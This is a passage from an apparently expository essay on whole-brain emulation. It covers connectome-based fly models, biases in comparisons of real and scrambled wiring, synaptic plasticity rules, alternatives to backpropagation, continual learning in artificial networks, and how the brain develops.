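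To find the 734 values, they trained the model to estimate movement in video clips, using the methods engineers use to train artificial networks and no recordings of neural activity. They repeated the training 50 times and compared the ten best models with the results of 26 earlier studies. The median of the ten models correctly predicted whether a cell responds more strongly to light or to dark for all 32 cell types where this was already known. The models also correctly identified T4 and T5 as the fly's motion detectors and predicted that the cells feeding them have no preferred direction.

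Further tests separated the effects of the map and the training. Models with the full map but random cell properties still predicted preferences for light or dark quite well, but predicted preferences for direction of movement poorly. Trained models given only which types of cell connect, without the detailed pattern of connections, also predicted badly. For these cells, the wiring provides much of the information needed to predict what they do, and knowing the circuit's task provides much of the rest. A similar method would be harder to apply to an area of human cortex, because nobody could reduce its function to a single task.

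Even together, the map and the task did not fully determine how the modeled cells behaved. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, points to two groups among the 50 trained models with almost equal errors, 5.297 and 5.316. A type of motion detector called T4c preferred one direction of movement in one group and the opposite direction in the other. Having the lowest error was therefore little reason to trust a model's prediction of which direction T4c prefers.

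### Flies with simulated bodies

Some groups have put their models into virtual bodies. In *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (2025), Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues built a detailed fly that walks and flies in a physics simulator. It moves realistically, but its controller is an artificial network trained by trial and error, without using the fly's connectome. Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence that a model's wiring is right, because a well-trained controller with quite different wiring can produce it.

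John Minnick and colleagues made a bolder claim for the wiring in *Sensorimotor behaviour from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026). Their model joins the brain to the nerve cord, which contains the neurons that drive the legs and wings, and it needs no training. To test whether the wiring mattered, they compared the model with a rewired version in which each neuron kept its number of connections. But according to Liu, both versions used the model's published settings. If those settings happen to suit the real wiring, they put the rewired version at a disadvantage and may explain as much of the difference between the two as the wiring does.

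The result can also depend on which connections are rewired. Liu describes a 2026 study by Gyujeong Park, who let simulated agents evolve separately with real and rewired fly connections. Whether the real connectome did better depended on how much of the link between sensory and motor neurons the rewired version kept. A rewired network may fail only because that link is broken, and such a failure is not evidence about the wiring in between.

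### Filling the gaps with recordings

If wiring leaves many values open, researchers can try to infer them by recording neural activity. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied how many neurons they would have to record. They simulated pairs of networks with the same wiring. One stood in for the brain, and they adjusted the unknown cell properties of the other to reproduce the first network's activity. According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, they found that wiring alone often allows many different patterns of activity, but that recordings from a small subset of the neurons can remove the ambiguity.

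This works for the same reason that a second measurement settled the two-neuron example. Each recorded neuron's activity depends on the neurons that send it signals, so it also carries information about their properties. The map shows which neurons those are. Without it, the modeller would also have to estimate the strength of every possible connection, and the same recordings would leave far more undetermined.

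The result matters most for large brains, where researchers can record only some of the neurons. But it comes from simulations in which the researchers knew that the map was complete and the equations were right. In the worm, fitting connection strengths to measured responses didn't produce a good match, partly because the model lacked peptide signals. Recordings can't make up for a kind of signal that the model leaves out, because they only help set the values of what it already includes.

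### When the real wiring beats a scrambled copy

Modellers often argue that wiring matters by showing that a real connectome performs better than a scrambled one. A November 2026 preprint by Liu shows how much this result depends on the values chosen for quantities that the connectome does not specify. Suppose some unmeasured quantity in a circuit could be either low or high. When it is low, the real wiring scores 0.9 and the scrambled wiring scores 0.5. When it is high, the scores are reversed.

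A modeller who adjusts the setting until the real wiring works will choose the low one, where the real wiring scores 0.4 higher than the other version. Tuning each version separately gives both a score of 0.9. If an experiment then shows that the animal's brain runs at the high setting, the real wiring scores 0.4 lower than the other version. These results differ because each method makes a different comparison. Tuning on the real wiring shows how well one wiring's settings suit another. Tuning separately compares what each wiring can do at its best. Tuning within measured limits comes closest to showing what the wiring does for the animal.

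Liu applied these three ways of tuning to models of two fly circuits. One is the mushroom body, the part of the fly's brain that learns to associate smells with reward or punishment. The model learned 60 smells in a row, and its score was the fraction it still got right at the end. Liu tried 200 combinations of seven unmeasured values, including how many cells respond to a smell and how quickly synapses change. The other circuit is the fly's compass, a ring of neurons on which a patch of activity marks the direction the fly is facing. Liu had no independent measurement to limit the compass model's settings. The table shows how much better the real wiring performed than a scrambled version.

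| What the scrambling changed | Tuned on the real wiring | Each wiring tuned separately | Tuned within measured limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom body: mixed up reward and punishment dopamine | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| Mushroom body: shuffled which cells have which outputs | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| Mushroom body: rewired the outputs | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.07 |
| Compass: rewired the whole circuit (memory score) | +0.72 | about +0.61 | no data |

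Keeping reward and punishment dopamine apart was an advantage in all three comparisons. Among the 95 combinations at which the real wiring learned well, it did better than the mixed version in 88% and never did worse. The layout of the compass also mattered. The real circuit kept its patch of activity going in the dark in 42% of 400 combinations, while the fully rewired circuits never did. However, Liu reports that when Yad and Nabila tuned every neuron separately in another 2026 study, scrambled compass wiring could hold a direction, though not on a ring. The real layout may therefore be necessary for this mechanism, but not the only way to remember a heading.

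The result for the mushroom body's output wiring was less secure. The mushroom body's main cells, the Kenyon cells, come in three broad types, and the result depended almost entirely on one of them, called α′β′, which makes up 17.7% of all Kenyon cells. With the real wiring, the model learned well when few of the cells responding to a smell were α′β′ cells, and badly when many were. Scrambling mixed the outputs of all three types, so the scrambled versions performed about equally well whatever the proportion.

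Experiments suggest that α′β′ cells are the easiest of the three to excite, so their share of the active cells should be above 17.7%. But the real wiring reached the required level of learning in only 26 of the 105 combinations above that figure. A modeller who adjusted the settings until the real wiring learned would therefore tend to pick a proportion that flies probably don't have. When Liu allowed only proportions above 17.7%, the real wiring went from 0.09 ahead to 0.09 behind.

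The model performs poorly with the fly's real wiring, but real flies learn smells well, so something is wrong with the model. Its results don't show that the wiring is worse than random. Chan and colleagues, whose imaging results Liu uses, found in 2026 that an average smell activates about 30% of α′β′ cells, 10% of αβ cells and 7% of γ cells. The fly has 917, 1,771 and 2,489 cells of these types, so about 275, 177 and 174 are active, and α′β′ cells make up 44% of the 626 active cells. At shares of 34% to 50%, the model with the real wiring remembered smells at almost exactly the level of chance, and it learned well enough in only one of 120 combinations. The model may lack some form of inhibition or misrepresent what the α′β′ cells' outputs do.

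A test on the visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues showed the bias even more clearly. Liu flipped the wiring so that every connection pointed the opposite way across the visual field. With its readout adjusted to match, the flipped network should work nearly as well as the original, and its error can be as low as 5.36, compared with 5.25 for the real wiring. But with the settings and readout trained on the real wiring, its error was 7.01. A version with spatially scrambled connections had a lower error, 5.74, even though scrambling destroys the patterns that neurons use to detect movement. The flipped network did worse than the scrambled ones in all 50 trained models. Liu gave five of the models ten times as much retraining, and the flipped network still did worse.

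For comparison, a network that always reports no movement has an error of 5.77. The network with the copied wiring did worse than this because its settings came from a different network, even though the same wiring could have done the job almost perfectly with the right settings.

To estimate the bias, Liu compared scrambled circuits with one another, labelling one of each pair "real" and choosing the settings that made it work. This gave the labelled circuit a false advantage on average. In the mushroom body the false advantage was less than 0.02, too small to explain the main results. In one compass comparison it was 0.18, nearly half the apparent benefit of the real wiring.

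The preprint uses simplified models without individual spikes, and its evidence for the reversal in the mushroom body comes from fairly few combinations of values. A second run with fresh samples gave the same reversal, at +0.12 and −0.07, but only 11 of its combinations both allowed the real wiring to learn and fell above 17.7%. Liu wrote down the predictions for that run beforehand but didn't register them with anyone else. The main criticism of earlier comparisons doesn't depend on these numbers, because choosing settings to suit one side would favour that side in almost any comparison.

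### Experiments that could settle the question

The mushroom-body dispute shows why one more measurement may not be enough. In Liu's model, researchers only had to learn whether α′β′ cells made up less than about 15% of the active cells or more than about 22%. Imaging put the share at 44%, but it also showed that the model couldn't learn under realistic conditions. Researchers now need to build a model that can learn with that share, then compare the real and scrambled wiring again. If the real wiring performs better with values that match the fly's, the claim about its outputs will be much stronger.

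Testing this on a whole nervous system would require the kind of data that the detail-first strategy calls for. Zanichelli and colleagues say that data sets combining structure and activity from one individual are exceptionally rare. They want experimenters to use the wiring diagram to choose which neurons to stimulate, and to measure how strongly each one affects the others. Modellers could then fit the unknown values in their models to some of these responses and predict the rest. Models with scrambled wiring would need the same amount of tuning, within the same measured limits.

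The worm is the obvious place to start because it has few enough neurons to stimulate one by one. Randi and colleagues suggest also stimulating several at once, which would reveal effects that no single stimulation can. Researchers could fit a model only to single stimulations, then test whether it predicts what happens when two neurons act together. They could use the synapses alone at first, then add the peptide map and see how much the predictions improve. If the predictions became accurate, the worm would be the first animal whose wiring and chemistry were known to be enough to predict its neural activity. If they stayed poor even with both maps and well-measured cells, copying a larger brain from its anatomy would look much less promising.

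## Why plasticity makes copying harder

Even if researchers filled in every value that a connectome leaves out, they would know only what a brain was like at the moment it died. A living brain is always changing its synapses. A copy that couldn't do the same would start out accurate but become less so over time, because it wouldn't learn what the original would have learned.

Henry Molaison's condition partly resembled that of a brain copy without plasticity. In 1953 a surgeon treating his epilepsy removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of his brain. Molaison could still hold a conversation and remember his childhood, but he formed almost no lasting memories of new events, and for decades he failed to recognise researchers who had met him many times. He did get better at some skills, such as tracing a star in a mirror, because other parts of his brain could still change. A copy with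 no plasticity couldn't learn even those skills, and this might show up in a week-long test but not in a ten-minute one.

Zanichelli and colleagues rate plasticity on a scale from a completely static network to one that grows and prunes connections. They separately rate whether a model can learn over seconds, days or years. The fly models of Shiu and Lappalainen are at the static end because their connection strengths stay fixed while they run.

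Adding the wrong rule of change can be worse than adding none. The simplest version of Hebb's idea is

Δw = η x y

where x is the activity of the sending neuron, y is the activity of the receiving neuron, and η sets the speed of learning. If x is always 1, y equals w and η is 0.01, each step makes the synapse 1% stronger. After 500 steps it is about 145 times as strong as when it started. Real neurons have other processes that hold this growth in check, and a copy needs those too.

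### From milliseconds to months

The fastest changes last a fraction of a second. When spikes arrive in quick succession, a synapse's signals can weaken because it runs short of transmitter, or strengthen because it releases more than usual. For synapses between certain pyramidal cells, *A unified model of short- and long-term plasticity* uses time constants of 50 and 200 milliseconds for these effects.

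The brain's wiring changes over days. Most excitatory synapses on a pyramidal cell sit on spines, tiny bumps on the dendrites that researchers can watch through a microscope in a living animal. *Stability and dynamics of dendritic spines in macaque prefrontal cortex* reports spines that formed or disappeared within a week, some within four hours. *Chronic 2P-STED imaging reveals high turnover of dendritic spines in the hippocampus* reports that mice gained and lost many spines over four days. In *A subpopulation of cortical VIP-expressing interneurons with highly dynamic spines*, researchers followed 16 dendrites in five mice for up to 54 days. Spines kept forming and disappearing, but their average density stayed at about 0.75 per micrometre.

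If someone could map the same mouse's brain twice, a month apart, the two maps would probably show similar numbers of synapses but many different connections. This doesn't rule out copying, because some spines last much longer than others and may hold the longest-lasting memories. But each map would include connections that were about to disappear, and the wiring diagram doesn't show which ones they are.

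Neurons' activity also changes while behaviour stays the same, which neuroscientists call representational drift. Laura Driscoll and colleagues trained mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze until they made almost no mistakes, then kept recording from their parietal cortex. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* describes how individual neurons gradually came to prefer different places in the maze. A decoder, a program that works out what the mouse is doing from its neural activity, did worse the further a recording was from the day the decoder was trained. According to *The brain in motion*, researchers have seen such changes over hours to weeks in the hippocampus, motor regions and several other areas. *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time* reports drift in people too.

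Behaviour could stay stable despite drift if the changes cancel out for the neurons that read the signal. Suppose a downstream cell adds the activities of two neurons. On Monday they fire at 3 and 1, and on Friday at 1 and 3, but the sum is still 4. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* describes this as drift in a "null coding space". The failing decoders suggest that the cancellation isn't complete, at least for the readouts that researchers chose, so the downstream cells may have to keep adjusting too.

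Drift is not a direct measure of changing synapses, though. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* reviews theories that attribute drift to noisy Hebbian learning or to new memories partly overwriting old ones, but *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* proposes a mechanism that requires no synaptic change. Some drift also comes from animals sampling the same scene differently from day to day. The amount of drift varies too, and *Memory engram stability and flexibility* cites studies in which the same group of neurons kept representing a memory.

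Drift makes it a mistake to require each model neuron in an emulation to keep matching its original for weeks, because the mouse's own neurons wouldn't pass that test. If random events cause some of the drift, a faithful copy would drift differently from the mouse, and the useful test would be whether it kept its skills as it drifted.

### How a synapse changes

Hebb's formula can only strengthen a synapse, because a neuron's activity is never negative. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) can also weaken one, depending on which neuron fires first. As Sjöström and Gerstner (2010), in *Spike-timing dependent plasticity*, explain, experimenters typically make two connected neurons fire a few milliseconds apart, repeat this 50 to 100 times, and measure how much the synapse has changed. They often fit the results with

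W = A₊ exp(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt is positive

W = −A₋ exp(Δt/τ₋) if Δt is negative

where Δt is the time from the sending neuron's spike to the receiving neuron's spike. The As set the largest possible change, and the τs set how quickly the effect fades as the spikes move apart. *When Long-Range Zero-Lag Synchronization is Feasible in Cortical Networks* gives values fitted to Bi and Poo's 1998 experiments, which paired spikes 60 times in rat hippocampal neurons. They are A₊ = 0.78, A₋ = 0.27, τ₊ = 16.8 milliseconds and τ₋ = 33.7 milliseconds.

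If the receiving neuron fires 10 milliseconds after the sender, W is 0.78 × exp(−10/16.8), or 0.43, so sixty pairings make the synapse 43% stronger. If the pairings contribute equally, each adds about 0.7%, and the first raises a synapse of strength 1 to 1.007. If the receiving neuron fires 10 milliseconds before the sender, W is −0.27 × exp(−10/33.7), or −0.20, and sixty pairings make the synapse 20% weaker.

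The formula summarizes one kind of experiment and fails in others. It predicts less strengthening when the pairs come faster than about 25 times a second, because each spike of the receiving neuron then falls shortly before the sender's next spike. In experiments, the connection strengthens more at these rates. Sjöström and Gerstner describe a rule based on three spikes that handles this case, and cite evidence that the receiving neuron's voltage matters more than its spikes.

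Behaviour is a bigger problem because a mouse may have to wait seconds to find out whether a turn was a good one. For two spikes a second apart, the formula gives a change of around 10^−26, so something else must link events that far apart.

One candidate came from place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot, called the cell's place field. A place cell sometimes produces a plateau potential, a large and unusually long electrical event in its dendrites. Inputs that were active within a few seconds before or after the plateau can then change strength. This is behavioural-timescale synaptic plasticity (BTSP), and a single plateau can be enough to give a silent cell a place field. Milstein, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations*, triggered plateaus in mice running around a circular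 track about 185 centimetres long. In most cells that already had a place field, the field moved towards where the mouse had been during the plateau. Its new peak was on average about 20 centimetres from there.

BTSP differs from STDP in more than speed. According to *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)*, it depends on when an input is active relative to a gating signal from another brain region, and it doesn't require the receiving neuron's own spikes. STDP still applies at some synapses, though. *Wired together, change together* found that millisecond patterns of spikes predicted lasting changes in transmission from pyramidal cells to a type of inhibitory neuron.

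Dopamine can also bridge a gap of seconds. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, describe rules in which activity in both neurons leaves a temporary mark on the synapse, called an eligibility trace. The trace changes nothing by itself. The synapse changes only if a further signal arrives before the trace fades, at a rate of

dw/dt = e × M

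where e is the trace and M is the signal. Suppose the trace starts at 1 and fades with a time constant of two seconds. If dopamine arrives one second later, it finds a trace of 0.61. If it arrives after ten seconds, the trace is down to 0.007 and the synapse hardly changes. A negative M weakens the synapse. The error δ in temporal-difference learning, which dopamine neurons seem to signal, could therefore serve as M.

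There is good evidence for such a window in the striatum. *Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity* (Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues, 2020) reports that a burst of dopamine enlarges a spine only if it comes within a few seconds of paired spikes. But dopamine may not be enough. *Coincidence of cholinergic pauses, dopaminergic activation and depolarisation of spiny projection neurons* (Reynolds, Avvisati and colleagues, 2022) reports that the synapse strengthened when dopamine coincided with a pause in another neuromodulator, acetylcholine, and with a rise in the receiving cell's voltage. If so, a model that copied only the dopamine signal would strengthen synapses that stay unchanged in a real striatum.

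A brain scan would miss eligibility traces, since standard electrical recordings don't show them and they fade in seconds. The copy would lose very little, perhaps what the brain had learned in the last few moments before the scan. It would matter much more if the modeller didn't know how long the traces last or which signals act on them, because the copy would learn the wrong things from then on.

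### Two rules in one neuron

Modellers usually assign one learning rule to all the synapses from one group of cells to another. In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) found that different rules can apply even within a single neuron. They watched individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice learning a movement. The pyramidal cells they studied have apical dendrites, which reach up towards the surface of the brain, and basal dendrites, which spread around the cell body.

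On the basal dendrites, the synapses that grew stronger tended to be active at the same time as the cell's own spikes, much as Hebb's rule predicts. On the apical dendrites, they tended to be active at the same time as neighbouring synapses. When the researchers stopped the cells from firing, basal synapses strengthened less, but apical ones were unaffected. This makes the evidence for the role of spikes much firmer than a correlation would.

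Wright and colleagues studied one kind of cell in one area, so nobody knows how common the arrangement is. The second rule's purpose is also unclear. UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* connects it to the credit assignment problem, which is how each synapse can change in a way that serves the whole animal's goals when it has only local information. Two rules might let a cell learn different things from different inputs. Having two rules might be an important design principle for builders to copy, or it might be a quirk of how cortical cells grow.

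Emulation researcher Kenneth Hayworth presented the study in September 2025 at a journal club on decoding memories from a static map of synapses (Carboncopies Foundation, *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules across dendritic compartments*, 2025). A good map shows whether each synapse is on an apical or a basal dendrite. If location decides the rule, a modeller can use the map to assign the right rule to each synapse once experimenters have worked out what the rules are. But learning can also change ion channels and make a dendrite more excitable, as *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain* describes, and an ordinary connectome doesn't show those changes.

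### Working out the rule from recordings

Nobody can track every synapse of a behaving animal, so researchers try to infer the rules by which synapses change. They simulate several candidate rules and compare the resulting activity with recordings.

In *Synaptic plasticity rules driving representational shifting in the hippocampus* (2025), Madar, Jiang and colleagues used recordings from 11 mice that ran laps on a virtual track. The researchers followed 2,235 place fields in CA1, a part of the hippocampus, and 414 in CA3, another part that sends signals to CA1. Many fields stayed in place, but others moved steadily from lap to lap, mostly backwards along the track but sometimes forwards.

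Earlier modellers had explained the backward movement by STDP, in which inputs that fire just before a place cell grow stronger, so the cell fires a little sooner on the next lap. Madar and colleagues built a model cell with this rule and found that its field hardly moved when it fired at realistic rates. Consistent backward movement required unrealistically fast firing, and even then the fields didn't move at the wide range of speeds seen in the mice. Changing the strength and timing of the rule didn't help. A model with BTSP matched the mice much better, because occasional plateaus at different places could move a field by various amounts in either direction.

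This is strong evidence against the usual form of STDP as the cause of those movements, but weaker evidence for the details of the rule that did better. Milstein and colleagues had concluded that a plateau strengthens weak inputs and weakens strong ones. Madar and colleagues assumed instead that a plateau only strengthens inputs, while a separate process keeps the cell's total input from growing. Their model could still reproduce the earlier experiments.

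An example with two synapses shows how this can happen. Suppose their strengths are 1 and 3. One rule moves both directly to 2. Under another rule, the plateau adds 2 to the first synapse, so both are at 3, and a second process then scales both down until the total is back at 4, which also leaves them at 2 each. A researcher who saw only the result couldn't tell which rule had produced it. But if both synapses had started at 1, the first rule would give 2 and 2, and the second would give 3 and 1. Recordings of ordinary behaviour may never include a case where two rules give different results, so experimenters have to create one.

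Milstein and colleagues tested another pair of explanations. They found that inputs tended to weaken at places where the cell's voltage was already high. Either the voltage or the existing strength of the synapses could have been the cause, because strong synapses produce a high voltage. When the researchers changed the voltage artificially, the direction of plasticity didn't follow it, which pointed to synapse strength. However, Cone and Shouval (2021) showed in *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields* that a model with separate traces for strengthening and weakening also fits observations of BTSP. According to *A generalized mathematical framework for the calcium control hypothesis*, the biological mechanism remains unclear.

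The same problem affects STDP, although researchers have much cleaner data on it. *General differential Hebbian learning* fits Bi and Poo's measurements with a rule based on how quickly the neurons' signals rise and fall, but the rule leaves about 27% of the variation unexplained. It also differs from the usual exponential formula, so the two could predict different results for spike patterns that Bi and Poo never tested.

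Researchers can also search a wide range of possible rules automatically. In 2024 Yash Mehta and colleagues described a method that adjusts a flexible formula until a simulated animal's learning matches a real one's. For fruit flies choosing between smells, the results suggested a rule that includes active forgetting. The method reduces the risk that researchers consider only the rules they already like, but a more flexible formula can also fit the same data in more ways. The slowest rules are hard to study by any method because, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, even the longest recordings of brain activity are at least a hundred times shorter than an animal's life.

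### Why the brain probably doesn't run backpropagation

Engineers know the learning rule of an artificial network because they wrote it. It is almost always some form of backpropagation. A chain of two connections shows what backpropagation requires. The input is 1, the first weight is 0.5 and the second is 2, so the middle unit's activity is 0.5 and the output is 1. If the output should have been 2, the error is 1.

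The second weight changes by the learning rate (0.1) times the error (1) times the middle unit's activity (0.5), and becomes 2.05. The first weight's change depends on how much the middle unit affected the output, so the algorithm multiplies by the second weight's old value, giving a change of 0.1 × 1 × 2 × 1. The first weight becomes 0.7, and the output rises to about 1.44.

If a brain used backpropagation, a synapse early in a chain would change according to the strength of synapses further along. Error signals would have to travel back through connections whose strengths matched those of the forward connections and kept matching as both changed. Biologists know of no general mechanism that copies strengths in this way. Backpropagation also works in two phases. The network first computes its output and stores every unit's activity, then sends the errors back without disturbing that activity.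 The cortex has many feedback connections, but they affect the ordinary firing of the cells they reach.

Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues reported in 2016 that the feedback weights don't have to match the forward weights. In their method, feedback alignment, errors travel back through fixed random weights. Suppose the example above sends the error back through a weight of −0.7 instead of the second weight. At first, the first weight falls when it should rise. Once it becomes negative, the ordinary rule for the second weight starts to push that weight down too. When the second weight also becomes negative, it has the same sign as the feedback weight, and the product of the two forward weights is positive, so the network can reach the right answer.

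In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and some units signal the difference between the predicted and actual activity. Activity throughout the network then shifts until the remaining errors are as small as possible, and each connection changes according to the activity and error at its two ends. The network therefore doesn't need a separate step to send errors back. Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues argued in 2024 that the order of these changes is important. In what they call prospective configuration, neurons first settle into the activity they should have after learning, and the synapses then change to make that activity easier to produce next time.

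In the paper's example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon, but an injured ear leaves it able only to smell the fish. In a small network representing this, the sight of the river activates one middle unit, which predicts both the sound and the smell, and every weight starts at 1. After one step of backpropagation at a learning rate of 0.1, the predicted sound falls to 0.81, but the predicted smell also falls, to 0.9, because both depend on the middle unit. With prospective configuration, the middle unit settles at two-thirds before the weights change, a compromise between the river and the smell, which pull it toward 1, and the missing sound, which pulls it toward 0. The same learning rate then gives a sound of 0.92 and a smell of 0.99. The network learns less from one step, but relative to the drop in predicted sound, the predicted smell falls less than a third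 as much as it does with backpropagation.

These substitutes haven't yet matched backpropagation on the largest tasks. In 2018, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested several on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Feedback alignment classified about 7% of the test images correctly on the first guess, versus about 29% for backpropagation in the same type of network. The next year, Mohamed Akrout and colleagues came close to backpropagation on ImageNet by having the feedback weights learn to match the forward ones. That removes the need to copy connection strengths directly, but the network still needs separate phases.

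Predictive coding works about as well as backpropagation in fairly small image networks. When Luca Pinchetti and colleagues compared the two in 2024, predictive coding fell behind as the networks got deeper. Francesco Innocenti and colleagues trained predictive-coding networks of more than 100 layers in 2025, though on simple tasks. Predictive coding also takes many extra calculations per example on ordinary chips, because the network's activity has to settle. No leading language model is known to use any of these methods.

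Their poor scaling isn't strong evidence about the brain, since engineers have spent decades tuning chips and software for backpropagation. The brain might also approximate backpropagation by other means. Gerstner and colleagues point out that a single broadcast signal like dopamine can't replace backpropagation's errors, because each neuron would need its own. The apical dendrites that Wright and colleagues studied receive many feedback connections, and some theorists think they carry these neuron-specific errors. If so, the brain's rule might be another approximation to a method engineers already have, and copying it would bring little benefit, except perhaps on different hardware.

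### Networks that forget, and networks that stop learning

An artificial network can change for as long as it is being trained, but training on new material tends to damage what it learned before. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in 1989 with a network that learned to add one to other numbers. When they then trained it to add two, it quickly lost the ability to add one. They called this catastrophic interference, and most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting.

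A network can forget an old task when it learns a new one because both tasks use the same weights. For example, suppose a unit multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight of 0.5 and adds the results. It has learned an old task, which is to answer 1 when both inputs are 1. The new task is to answer 0 when only the first input is 1. Training on the new task pushes the first weight to 0, and the answer to the old task drops to 0.5. Weights of 0 and 1 would work for both tasks, but the second input is always 0 in the new task, so its weight never changes. Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training, would fix the problem here.

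James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind tried another remedy in 2017, inspired by the idea that brains protect important synapses. Their method estimates how much each weight matters to earlier tasks and makes the important ones harder to change. This reduces forgetting, but as a network protects more of its weights, it has less capacity to learn new tasks. Brains face a similar trade-off, and they make some circuits much harder to change after critical periods in development.

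A network can also lose the ability to learn new tasks even when it doesn't need to remember old ones. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this by training networks on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of ImageNet picture apart. They never tested the networks on earlier tasks. Accuracy fell from up to 89% on early tasks to about 77% by the 2,000th, roughly the same as a network with no middle layers. They found similar losses in a network that gradually learned more categories of picture, and in a simulated walking robot when the friction of the ground kept changing.

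Some of the damage is easy to understand. A unit whose nonlinearity turns negative sums into zero can end up with a negative sum for every input. Its output is then always zero, and small changes to its weights make no difference, so backpropagation doesn't adjust them. The unit can recover only if its inputs change. Other units come to duplicate each other, and some weights grow so large that ordinary training steps hardly affect them.

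Dohare and colleagues kept networks learning by continually giving new random weights to a few units that contributed little. This loosely resembles spine turnover, since both add new connections while most of the network stays in place. In the same year, Clare Lyle and colleagues found that loss of plasticity has several separate causes, and that combining fairly standard methods for controlling the size of weights and activities prevented much of it. In 2025 a group including Dohare reported that replacing individual weights can work better than replacing whole units in small networks and in those that use layer normalisation, a common way of keeping activities in range. The problem therefore looks treatable, though most of these tests used networks far smaller than a modern language model.

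Companies mostly avoid these problems by not changing a released language model's weights and training a new version some months later on a mixture of old and new material. Between versions, a model can keep notes, search files or reread earlier conversations. These methods work well for facts, because a note that a customer has moved house is as good as a memory of it. They work less well for skills that take long practice, because such skills may be impossible to write down. Molaison had roughly the opposite problem, since he could improve at mirror drawing but couldn't remember having done it before.

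More direct solutions are at the research stage in 2026. Jessy Lin and colleagues gave a language model a large bank of memory slots and, when it learned new facts, changed only the slots most specific to those facts. In their 2025 experiments, training all the weights on new facts reduced the model's score on an older set of questions by 89%. Their method reduced it by only 11%, and the model learned as many of the new facts. The same year, Google researchers published Hope, a design in which some parts of the network update often and others rarely, much as fast and slow changes coexist in a brain. Both groups worked with models of around a billion weights, far smaller than the leading ones. Neither group showed a model learning from its own experience for months without losing old skills.

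## What development and the genome allow to be copied

A brain grows from a single fertilised cell, and its neurons start signalling long before its wiring is finished. To copy the brain plan of a species rather than one animal's brain, researchers can either reproduce this growth or work out which features of the finished brain matter and build those directly. The Blue Brain Project took something like the second route by starting with full-grown cells. The choice depends partly on how much of the plan is in the genome and how readable it is there.

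### How a brain grows

In the first weeks of a human pregnancy, a sheet of cells folds into a tube, and the brain develops from the tube's walls. According to *The Triad of Blood–Brain Barrier Integrity*, a review about strokes around birth, these cells first divide into pairs of identical cells, which increases their number. Later they divide unequally and produce neurons, mostly between the eighth and eighteenth weeks for the neocortex. Ten rounds of equal division turn one cell into 1,024, and an eleventh doubles that, so a small change in one rule about timing could produce a much larger cortex without a separate instruction for each new neuron.

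The neurons then migrate. Excitatory neurons move outwards along radial glia, long cells that act as scaffolding, while inhibitory neurons move in sideways. Once a neuron has settled, it sends out an axon with a growth cone at its tip. *Early neural disruption and auditory processing outcomes in rodent models* describes how receptors on the cone detect chemicals that attract or repel it. Cells in different regions switch on different genes, which creates a pattern of chemicals that steers the axon to its target. The first synapses don't always work like adult ones. For example, the transmitter GABA inhibits neurons in a mature brain but excites them early in development, so a builder who tried to grow a brain from adult parts would give GABA the wrong early effect.

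Synapses start to form before the 27th week of pregnancy, but most form after birth, according to *Physical biology of human brain development*. The brain grows about fivefold between infancy and adulthood, while the number of neurons hardly changes. It also makes far more synapses than it keeps. *Maturational Changes in Prefrontal and Amygdala Circuits in Adolescence* reports that about half the synapses in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning, disappear between adolescence and adulthood. *Physical biology* says this pruning ends at sexual maturity, but *Postnatal development of layer III pyramidal cells* cites evidence that it continues into a person's twenties in one prefrontal area.

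Activity helps determine which connections survive, and some of it begins before the animal can see. In newborn mice, waves of spikes cross the retina about once a minute, as *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves* describes. Only neighbouring cells fire together, so a Hebbian rule can use the waves to sort incoming axons by where they come from. *Retinal waves are likely to instruct the formation of eye-specific retinogeniculate projections* (Feller, 2009) reviews experiments in which axons from the two eyes failed to separate properly when researchers disrupted the waves. *Rules for Shaping Neural Connections in the Developing Brain* speculates that the waves evolved as a substitute for vision in animals that develop inside an egg or a womb.

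Some circuits can form without this activity, though. In *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity* (2024), researchers raised zebrafish larvae in an anaesthetic that stopped their neurons from spiking. Once the drug had washed out, the fish could swim and usually turned to follow a moving pattern. A mammal's visual cortex may depend more on activity than this reflex does, so a builder would have to find out for each circuit whether it needs this activity to develop.

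### Too little DNA for a wiring list

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, so it can hold two bits of information:

3.1 × 10^9 × 2 = 6.2 × 10^9 bits

That is about 775 megabytes. Now suppose the genome had to list the brain's connections one by one. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes log₂(8.6 × 10^10), or about 36 bits. For 10^14 synapses, the list would need

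10^14 × 36 = 3.6 × 10^15 bits

or roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Neuroscientists call this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, made the same calculation with 100 billion neurons and got 37 bits per synapse.

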